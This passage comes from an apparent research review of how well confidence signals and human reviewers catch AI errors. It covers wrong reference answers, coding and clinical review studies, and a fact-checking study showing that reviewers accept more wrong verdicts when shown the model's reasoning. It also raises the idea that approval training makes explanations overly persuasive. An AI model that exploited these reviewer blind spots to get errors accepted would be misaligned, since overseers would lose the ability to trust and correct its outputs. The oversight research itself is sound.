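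No human reviewers took part, and the classifier is a poor substitute for an expert because it resembles a reader who looks at length and tone and knows nothing about the subject. A geographer can spot a wrong river name even when the sentence sounds confident. The difference is clearest in the false-premise questions, where someone who knows the field may see at once that the thing in question does not exist. Pandey and colleagues claim only that a condition for users being unable to protect themselves is met, and they accept that measuring actual harm would take a study with people.

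An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't determine the false acceptance rate, even for a reader with no knowledge. Readers who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones might believe every answer or none. They would score 0.5 either way, but their false acceptance rate would be 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of signal. The researchers tried several that need only one answer, on trivia questions and on school mathematics problems:

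| Signal | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Balance of hedging and checking phrases | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

They built the last signal into a wrapper that runs each question five times and withholds the answer if the samples disagree too much. On 76 false-premise questions, confident invented answers fell from 57 (75%) to 2 (3%). On 103 ordinary factual questions, confident errors fell from 57% to 5%.

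The percentages for the ordinary questions convert to 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones before the wrapper was added, all given with high stated confidence. The wrapper let through 29 answers, 24 right and 5 wrong. If the 74 it withheld went to a reviewer, 20 of them would be right and 54 wrong. A wrapper that withholds nearly three-quarters of ordinary answers will also withhold many answers to trick questions, so the fall from 75% to 3% doesn't show that it recognises false premises.

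The same 59 errors all count as confident errors when the signal is stated confidence with a threshold of 80, but only 5 do when the signal is agreement among five samples. Those 5 are the errors the model repeats across samples. Changing the signal can therefore greatly change the number of shared misses, even with the same reviewers. Tan and colleagues' results on scale suggest that a larger model would repeat a larger share of its errors, so resampling would remove a smaller share.

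### When the reference answer is the mistake

All of these counts assume that the reference answers are right. In one set of trivia questions, the reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam singles titles, so the model was marked wrong for correctly answering eight. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) illustrates with this case that a right answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. Correcting the scores for this answer and several others that differed from the reference only in wording raised measured accuracy by three points for one model and four for another, and made both look much better calibrated.

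Labeling mistakes are concentrated among the cases where a model seems confidently wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared models' labels with those of paid crowd workers, using experts' labels to settle disagreements. The more confident the model was when it disagreed with the crowd, the more often the experts agreed with the model.

A short calculation shows how few bad references it takes. Let r be the share of reference answers that are wrong, a the model's true accuracy, h the share of its right answers above the confidence threshold, and m the share of its wrong answers above it. If references go wrong independently of the model, right answers that scoring marks wrong make up roughly

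rah / [rah + (1 − r)(1 − a)m]

of the apparent confident errors. (This leaves out the rare questions on which both the model and the reference are wrong.) Take r = 2%, h = 90% and m = 20%. For a model that is right 70% of the time, about 18% of the apparent confident errors are bad references. For one that is right 95% of the time, it is about 64%. The references have not changed, but there are fewer real errors to outnumber the false ones, so a question set that was good enough for an older model can badly misdescribe a newer one.

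Recent audits found proportions in this range and above it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that judge other models' answers. The judge's output is a verdict, and the confidence signal is the probability the judge gives that verdict. One judge was JEV, a cheap commercial service that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text, and another was OpenAI's GPT-6. Part of the study used 240 answers from the HaluEval set, where the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. By the set's labels, JEV made 30 errors and GPT-6 made 32. A member of the research team then re-judged every disputed answer without seeing the labels or the verdicts, and an author settled a few doubtful ones. With the corrected labels, JEV had 10 errors and GPT-6 had 4.

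Both judges were marked wrong on 26 of the answers, but the human decided that the label was wrong on 24 of those. An analyst who trusted the labels would have concluded that two very different systems were making the same mistakes, when in most of these cases both were right. Correcting the labels also reduced GPT-6's average gap between confidence and accuracy on the 240 answers from about 12 percentage points to 1. The counts of 10 and 4 include errors at every level of confidence, so they don't show how many confident errors remained after the correction.

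Correcting the labels can also reveal new errors. The paper's counts imply that 4 of JEV's final 10 errors had counted as correct under the old labels. More such cases may remain, because the team re-examined only a handful of the answers on which both judges agreed with the label. This kind of audit will seldom find a mistake that the label and both judges share.

In physics, the faulty reference solutions came from specialists. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to check apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on six sets of questions. Of 308 cases, 194 were faults in the question or its reference solution, 95 were right answers that the scoring software failed to recognise, and 19 were the model's own mistakes. On four of the sets, the physicists checked only questions that the model had apparently failed on every attempt,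 and only 12 of those 250 failures were real. Selecting questions that a model fails repeatedly can therefore mean selecting bad questions. Such repeated failures come close to the definition of self-consistent errors, although the wrong answers need not be identical.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing with problems that had never been published. Specialists in theoretical physics supplied 50 research calculations with their own solutions. GPT-6 Astra, using search and programming tools, solved 49, though the organisers had at first marked several of these wrong. When the organisers took the disputed answers back to the specialists, subtle errors turned up in the original solutions, and in each of these cases the corrected solution agreed with the model's. The study measured no confidence signal, so it is evidence about reference answers and not about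 any particular filter. It also suggests that an expert who compares an output with their own solution may sometimes reject a correct one.

Here too, a disagreement prompted the second look, so a mistake that a specialist and the model shared would have gone unnoticed. Chandra and colleagues mention that some contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely than if they had worked without them.

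Wrong reference answers are another possible explanation for the steady count of self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had people check 300 of the gradings and found one disagreement, but that check tested whether the grading software compared answers with references properly, so it would not have caught a wrong reference. As models improve with size, they give the true answer more often and more consistently, so they would produce more apparent self-consistent errors on questions with wrong references. How much of the trend this explains is unknown. Wrong references are less likely to account for the errors Simhi and colleagues found, because the model itself had given the reference answer six times, and the researchers discarded between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors to remove synonyms and other near matches.

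### Confident errors that hold up

Mistakes in the reference labels don't explain all of the errors. Li and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in which one answer is correct, and there the human reviewer mostly agreed with the labels. Of 60 pairs on which the labels favoured GPT-6 over JEV, the reviewer agreed on 56 and could not decide on the other 4. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, 12% of JEV's errors on this set were confident, compared with 25% of GPT-6's and 68% of those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-6 made far fewer errors than JEV, so it had about 6 confident errors to JEV's 9.

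These errors also depended on how elaborately the answers were written. In a further test, the researchers varied this for the better and worse answers in each pair. When the better answer was more elaborate, 1.8% of JEV's verdicts above the threshold were wrong, compared with 10.0% when the worse answer was more elaborate. For GPT-6, the figures were 3.9% and 4.9%. If elaborate writing also impresses reviewers, it could produce shared misses, at least with a judge like JEV, but the researchers did not test these pairs on people.

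Confidence did not separate correct from incorrect judgments on a sample of 200 general responses that the judges had to check for false statements without any evidence to consult. JEV agreed with the existing human labels 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an AUROC of 0.50. Two OpenAI models did about as badly and were even more confident. The team did not re-judge these labels, so some of the disagreement may again come from labeling errors.

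In the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues corrected the questions and the scoring, then examined the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong model, still got wrong in at least three of four attempts. On one question, the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. On another, about light passing through two slits, it used a wavelength in every attempt that it had been told to exclude. On a third, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it located the fragments' landing points in all four attempts from the motion of their centre of mass. That principle is sound, but it doesn't apply directly when the fragments land at different times.

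Different reviewers might catch different errors. A reviewer who rereads the question would catch the reciprocals, but one who checks the derivation line by line might approve it, because the physics is right but the solution doesn't give what the question asked for. To catch the error in the exploding projectile problem, a reviewer has to remember a condition that the solution never mentions.

The physicists in the audit identified all of these as errors, so experts can recognise them. But they were examining answers that had already been marked wrong, usually with a reference solution for comparison. Reviewers ordinarily have neither advantage. To measure how often experts accept such an answer, researchers have to show it to them without saying that it is wrong.

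## Experiments on the errors human reviewers miss

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on code. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. Two of the functions were correct, two had a silent defect that passed a set of automatic checks, and two visibly failed the checks, with a comment explaining what was wrong. Participants had to run the checks before handing over the code, and the researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent.

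They readily noticed the visible failures but fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 4 of the other 43 tasks they noticed the defect but failed to fix it. The remaining 39 give a false acceptance rate of 55%, which is an average over very different defects:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1–5) | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
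| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Report each machine's status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Order a waiting list | Uses the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Total members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

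Participants most often missed a defect of one extra character, a "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". The defect matters only when one class starts at the moment another ends. Participants spent longer on that task than on the refunds task, so haste is not the obvious explanation for why they missed this defect more often.

Participants with more programming skill fixed more of their silent defects. Self-rated beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

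The participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Time spent separated the two groups better. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest. But repairing a defect also takes time, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have exposed the defects people missed.

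### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed what participants did in each task from their messages, test runs and edits. The 43 failures divide as follows:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| The participant tested for some other problem | 5 |
| The participant produced output that exposed the defect but misread it | 5 |
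| The participant noticed the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The refund task illustrates the difference between these checks. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its code might not reveal that the program ignores refunds. A test with a cancelled charge checks a real requirement, but it would not reveal this error because the program handles cancellations correctly. Entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

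Some participants left the checking to the agent. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise the agent is checking its own work, and the reviewer will also miss any error the agent doesn't recognise.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. In the next three, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, even though they went beyond the required checks about as often as before (about 91% of tasks, compared with 92%). This suggests they chose better checks or interpreted the results better. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

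A visible failure may also make people more attentive for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

If the effect is real, it could create shared misses by itself. In the running example of 1,000 outputs, one in five flagged outputs is wrong, so reviewers get frequent reminders to be careful. Only about one in 18 of the 700 accepted outputs is wrong. An auditor reading those would see long runs of correct work and might relax, and so miss more of the confident errors even if they were no harder to spot than the flagged ones.

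### Judging an answer by its explanation

Someone who asks a model a factual question often has only the text of the answer to judge it by, whereas a programmer can run the code. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much that text helps people judge whether the answer is right. The researchers recruited 301 American adults online and gave each 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and for the trivia questions the researchers told them not to look anything up.

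With ordinary explanations, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60, depending on the model, while signals based on the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. These were older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), but the gap is an example of the hidden doubt described earlier, where the token probabilities contain a warning that the reader can't see.

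In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in answers with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident in answers with no explanation. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They also trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" and more if it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may teach models to write overly convincing explanations. The later section on such training discusses this idea.

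The researchers then used only the responses in which the wording matched the model's confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these did not improve. When people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the correct one.

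Matching the wording to the signal also has a drawback for anyone who wants a second check. A confident error would then begin with "I am sure", and the reader would trust it more. Readers would make better judgments on average, but they would more often miss the same errors as the model.

Steyvers and colleagues had both the model's confidence and people's estimates for every answer. Their main results compare each separately with whether the answer was correct, so they don't show how often people believed the wrong answers that the model was sure of. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to experts. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly in a survey did no better on it than the others, but they were not necessarily specialists.

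### Experts and long outputs

The fullest evidence on specialists comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, who had experts review long solutions in several fields. One of the fields was Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar. The experts caught very different shares of the errors:

| Reviewers and what they read | Flawed items | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician, whole answers to medical exam questions | 160 | 44% |
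| One lawyer, legal arguments sentence by sentence | 196 | 82% |
| One Lojban speaker, grammar arguments sentence by sentence | 98 | 87% |
| Majority of three clinicians, surgical arguments sentence by sentence | 39 | 90% |
| Programmers, programs with test cases to supply | 317 | 98% |

The clinicians in the top row could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, yet a single clinician accepted 56% of the flawed answers. GPT-4 made these errors on its own, though the researchers deliberately picked questions it tended to get wrong.

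Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right, but the clinicians still agreed with more than half of its answers afterwards. The clinician who reviewed every question agreed with the model on 69% of questions before the warning and 58% after it. The others, who divided the second reviews among themselves, agreed on 54% both before and after.

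Some of these apparent misses may not be mistakes, because the answer key followed American practice and many of the clinicians had trained in Britain. The researchers excluded 97 of the 319 questions because neither clinician had chosen the key's answer, which could have happened because the question was hard or because the key was wrong.

The fields also defined errors differently, which explains part of the spread. In the sentence-by-sentence reviews, a sentence counted as flawed only if at least two earlier reviewers had independently objected to it. Errors that experts tend to overlook would seldom meet this standard, so the rates of 82% to 90% are probably too favourable.

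The programmers' 98% is harder to dismiss, because test cases had confirmed that each program was faulty. Reviewers had to support their verdicts with one input on which the program failed or four on which it worked. GPT-4 had introduced the bugs, and the researchers kept only those it then failed to find when asked. People therefore caught nearly all of a set of errors that the model had missed, which is good evidence that a model and human reviewers can miss different errors. However, the model gave a verdict instead of a confidence score, and the programs were answers to competition problems, which are much easier to test than most professional work.

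The programmers did far worse on explanations that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. Their description of what was wrong matched the reference in only 26% of cases. Recchia and colleagues looked through examples and found that both people and models often overlooked subtle errors when the conclusion was correct. Disagreement about which flaw matters may partly explain the low figure.

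Reviewers of scientific papers also miss most planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a general medical journal read a manuscript with eight inserted weaknesses. They found two on average, and 16% found none.

Records of what AI agents did are longer still and can be tedious to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out what a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could correct the agent at any point, but ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result. In a later study, twelve people tried a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy did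 not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than with the old display. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

These participants were not experts, and their tasks were modest. There is little evidence on what an unaided person would miss in very long records, partly because researchers also find them impractical to read. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. The researchers had an AI model mark likely errors before a person reviewed each run. The resulting labels cannot show what people would have missed without this help. Reviewers can also rely on it too much, which the fact-checking studies in the next section examine.

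Evidence on subtlety and length comes mainly from AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors of graded severity into papers, and nearly all the AI systems caught more blatant errors than subtle ones. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), language models got worse at finding the decisive error as agent records grew longer. People may well show the same patterns, but the studies of experts above did not vary the length of an output while keeping the error fixed. Steyvers and colleagues did vary length, but even their long explanations typically had no more than 115 words.

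In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked AI-written mathematical proofs as correct or incorrect, and those marks became the reference labels, so a flaw the judges overlooked does not count as an error. Counting such misses requires checking the proofs in a way that does not depend on someone reading them.

### Errors that other methods found in published work

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind, a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the objects mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 authors. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a complete Lean version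 in 24 days.

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the translation exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 were serious enough that the team had to work around them. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the key steps. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves it by another route.

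This is strong evidence that a different method of checking can find errors that expert readers leave uncorrected, but weaker evidence about how often experts miss errors. Nobody knows how many mistakes referees and colleagues caught before publication, and readers may have noticed some of those that remained. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that mathematicians seldom correct such mistakes in public, and that the corrections survive as folklore among people in the field. The classification itself was right, so readers who trusted it were not misled.

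AI has also found errors in published papers. Castillo-Ramirez had AI check a few dozen papers, and it reported mistakes in five, including one of his own. The mistakes were real in all five. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 60 published papers about AI. The checker reported 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263, of which they considered 86 substantive. Confirming a mistake is much easier than finding it, because the checker has already located it. However, the checker caught only 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had inserted.

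Computer checking reduces people's job to making sure that the formal statement says what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it doesn't exclude zero. Lean would reject any proof of it, but only a reader can see that it is the wrong statement. Readers may also assume that Lean has checked more than it has. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not cover the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did.

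### What the miss rates leave out

These miss rates give only the total of the right-hand column in the first section's table. Only Steyvers and colleagues recorded how confident a model was in the flawed output. In the coding study, the experimenters designed the defects, so there was no natural confidence to record.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, which could bias the results. Briand and colleagues cited the objection that planted defects are easier to find. But Dissanayake and colleagues chose defects that would pass the automatic checks, which probably made them harder to find than average.

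Errors were also unusually common in these tests. Two-thirds of the functions in the coding study were faulty, as were nearly three-quarters of the medical answers. Reviewers who see one error in a hundred outputs would probably be less alert, so the studies may underestimate how much people miss at work. On the other hand, many participants were less skilled than the people a company would hire to review code, and they had less at stake. One said the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort.

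### Effort, skill or evidence

Reviewers may miss an error because they do not look hard enough, do not know what to look for, or do not have the information that would reveal it. An operator who wants fewer misses needs to know which cause applies, because extra time helps only with the first.

Some evidence suggests that lack of effort contributes to missed errors. Sixteen participants in the coding study fixed one silent defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves on average almost a point more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. However, they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough. The participant did nothing beyond the required checks in only 6 of the 43 failures, and the clinicians missed more than half of the flawed answers despite spending about half an hour on each. More reading time would probably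 have helped some of these reviewers, but they probably still would not have caught most of the errors.

Lack of skill seems to explain more of the failures. In 23 tasks people checked without looking for any particular risk, in 5 they tested for the wrong risk, and in 5 they had output that revealed the problem but did not understand it. The higher success rate of advanced programmers also suggests that skill matters. If skill is the problem, the operator should send outputs to specialists or tell reviewers which kinds of error to test for. Giving reviewers feedback on the errors they missed may also help, as it seemed to between the two rounds of the coding study.

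Lack of evidence and lack of skill overlap as causes of missed errors, because a skilled reviewer can often produce the missing evidence. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never saw a result that would have exposed the defect, although a simple test would have produced one. The programmers who had to supply test cases caught 98% of the bugs. The two groups had different tasks and different bugs, so this success can't be attributed entirely to the test-case requirement, but the requirement is easy to adopt.

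Sometimes evidence of an error exists but is hard to find. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. A reviewer who reads only the end of the record will probably miss why the run failed, and would benefit most from a tool that shows the claim beside the observation that contradicts it.

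Other errors are omissions, which leave nothing in the text to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. Together they caught 93, and all of them missed the other seven, where Litvak had deleted information. Human readers have the same difficulty, since they can only notice an omission if they know what should have been there.

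These causes also differ in how likely they are to make reviewers miss the same errors as the model. Low effort will coincide with high model confidence if reviewers check unflagged outputs less carefully. Missing knowledge will coincide with high confidence if the reviewer and the model learned the same mistaken belief. A test run or a formal proof is less vulnerable to either cause, because its result does not depend on how convincing the output is. But such checks exist mainly for code and mathematics, and the clinicians who accepted wrong diagnoses had no comparable check.

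## Studies in which people and models judge the same items

Jain and colleagues come closest to measuring model and human misses on the same errors. In their fact-checking system, people judge only the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence is 0.62 or less. For the study, though, the researchers had people judge all 1,918 sentences, including those the system would not send for review.

### What the DeepMind study measured

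The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on human demonstrations. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes what it finds, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate". The researchers used the agreement among its sampled runs as its confidence, leaving out runs with formatting faults.

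The human raters were 475 online workers who did their own research without seeing the model's work. Each sentence received between five and six ratings on average, and the researchers used the majority rating. They report accuracy for the whole set and for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The last column and the error counts below are calculated from those rates.

| | All 1,918 | Confidence 0.62 or below (280) | Confidence above 0.62 (1,638) |
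|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |
| Raters' accuracy (majority) | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |
| Model's errors | 236 | 111 | 125 |
| Raters' errors | 372 | 80 | 292 |

At this threshold, about one sentence in seven went to people, and those sentences contained 47% of the model's errors. The model made the other 125 errors with high confidence. People did better than the model on the flagged sentences and much worse on the rest, so the combination scored 89.3%, higher than either alone. The advantage disappeared at thresholds above about 0.74, because people then overruled the model on sentences where it was more accurate than they were.

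### The number that is missing

Jain and colleagues do not report, in the main results or the appendix, how many of the 125 confident errors the raters got right. That number would show directly how many misses were shared.

The raters' accuracy of 82% above the threshold can't replace it, because the model was right about most of those sentences. The raters made about 292 errors there. These could include all 125 of the model's errors or none of them. (The appendix gives the raters' majority accuracy on the full set as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. That would put them at about 87% above the threshold, but the possible overlap would still run from none to all.)

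A simple statistic would settle the matter. There are only two possible verdicts, so the model and the raters agree whenever both are wrong. If x is the number of sentences that both get wrong, they disagree on (125 − x) + (292 − x) sentences and agree on

1,638 − 417 + 2x = 1,221 + 2x.

The raters would have caught every confident error (x = 0) if they agreed with the model on 75% of the confident sentences, and none (x = 125) if they agreed on 90%. If their errors were independent of the model's, they would have missed about 22. The formula is approximate because the study counts a rater who declined to judge as wrong.

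The paper does report how raters did on the model's errors for the 280 flagged sentences. The figures come from a later round with different groups of raters, and they are averages of individual raters' accuracy, not majority votes. Raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the model judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong. If the raters' errors were independent of the model's, both figures would be about 67%.

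The overlap is mild. By calculation, a typical rater would share 43 of the model's 111 flagged errors, compared with 36 if the errors were independent, and the correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.1. Raters were less accurate on the sentences that the model got wrong, but this gap shrank when the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy. Raters with a bonus were right on 67.1% of those sentences, while their accuracy on the others stayed at about 70%, again by calculation. Some of the shared errors may therefore have come from lack of effort. But the improvement was only just statistically significant, and the researchers made many comparisons.

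If the same mild overlap held above the threshold, the majority of raters would share about 29 of the 125 confident errors. But confident errors may not resemble flagged ones. The model searched the web separately in each run and reached the same wrong verdict each time. If it did so because the most prominent web pages are wrong, raters who search for the same claim will find the same pages and make the same mistake. If the model instead kept misreading the sentence, a person would probably read it correctly. The study does not break down the confident errors by cause.

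### What counts as an error in this study

The output under review in this study is a one-word verdict on a sentence someone else wrote. Such a verdict can't be persuasive or long, so the study provides little evidence about errors that people miss because an output is persuasive or long. The researchers also used non-specialist raters, whom they recruited for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking.

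The reference answer for each sentence was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. Jain and colleagues checked some of these verdicts and found them very accurate, but any remaining mistakes would tend to hide overlap between the model's errors and the raters'. The study would not count an error that the fact-checkers shared with the model and the raters. If the model correctly rejected a false claim that the fact-checkers and the raters both believed, the study would record a model error that the raters "caught".

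### When reviewers see the model's reasoning

The raters described so far worked without the model's output, but a reviewer normally starts from it. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of seeing it by showing nine groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work and a tenth group none of it. Each group had about 72 people. The nine assisted groups saw a warning that the model could be wrong, both in the tutorial and beside the model's output.

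The table covers the 280 flagged sentences. The researchers do not state the "about 45%" in their text, but it follows from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

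Seeing the model's reasoning and verdict changed which errors people made, although it made little difference to the last column. Raters who saw them corrected many of their own mistakes, but they also accepted about 55% of the model's wrong verdicts, whereas raters who worked alone were wrong on 38.5% of the sentences the model got wrong. Without assistance, a rater was about 1.2 times as likely to be wrong on one of the model's errors as on an average sentence. With the full explanation, the ratio was about 1.8. As in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the totals stayed nearly the same while the overlap grew.

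Raters did significantly worse on the model's errors when they saw its verdict with support for it, whether that was evidence and reasoning or only a confidence score. The drop was smaller and could have been chance when they saw the verdict alone or the reasoning without a verdict. Search results and quotations caused no drop. They leave the rater to draw the conclusion, and they may be sound even when the model misinterprets them.

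The model's confidence was 62% or less for every sentence in the table. Some groups saw that number beside the verdict but still relied on the model too much. As the section on theory explained, a flag helps only if it changes what the reviewer does, and here a low number did not make people sceptical enough. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the full explanation.

One group saw two model outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the model, but they scored 64.9% overall, no better than people working alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that some may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of assistance.

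### Reviewers who improve with practice

In a further round, 264 raters saw search results and quoted evidence, the best form of assistance, and their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the flagged sentences. Combining these verdicts with the model's confident ones raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

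When the researchers retested the same pool of workers, practice had raised unassisted individuals' accuracy on all sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the flagged sentences, and the full explanation with a confidence score reduced their accuracy there from 74.1% to 70.0%. The false acceptance rate therefore applies only to the reviewers tested and the time of the test, so an operator who measured it a year ago should measure it again.

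At 91.3% accuracy, this system still makes about 168 errors, including 125 that the model made confidently, so no reviewer sees them. Even if reviewers judged every flagged sentence correctly, accuracy would reach only 93.5%.

To do better, the operator would have to look for errors among the accepted verdicts. Judging by the results on assistance, an auditor who reads a confident explanation before deciding whether to agree will probably accept more of the errors. It would be safer for auditors to reach their own verdict first and then compare it with the model's. This takes longer, and in this study the auditors would often be wrong when the two disagreed, since they made more than twice as many errors above the threshold as the model did. A disagreement should therefore lead to a closer check, not an automatic correction.

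### Where people and models make the same mistakes

Other studies compare what people and models find difficult. They cover more subjects than the DeepMind study but provide less evidence about which errors both models and reviewers miss. If a model errs mostly on questions that people also get wrong, reviewers will probably accept many of its errors. But most of these studies do not measure the model's confidence, so they cannot show whether it was confident in those errors.

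*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' wrong answers with students' on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so a model choosing among them at random would pick the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time. The ten Qwen and Llama models tested, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, picked it in 49% to 59% of their errors. The largest Qwen model made a quarter as many errors as the smallest, but its errors were at least as similar to the students'.

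How closely the models' errors resemble the students' depends on the form of the question. The figures above come from models that saw all the options and picked a letter. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each answer, without showing it the alternatives, its wrong answers matched the students' most common wrong answer only 39% to 44% of the time. This weaker result may be more relevant, because most outputs that people review are free text.

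On average, about 60% of students answered correctly, so usually only a minority chose even the most popular wrong option. A teacher reviewing the model's answer would probably recognise the misconception and reject the answer.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found shared errors that are harder to attribute to ignorance. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios, each with two possible completions. In one scenario, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder" because the soup is not on the stove, but both people and models often choose "warmer". People were right on 71% of the scenarios overall.

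Of 46 models, a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma matched people's results most closely. Its performance had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across 22 combinations of topic and question format. Because this figure comes from the best match, it overstates how closely the typical model resembled people.

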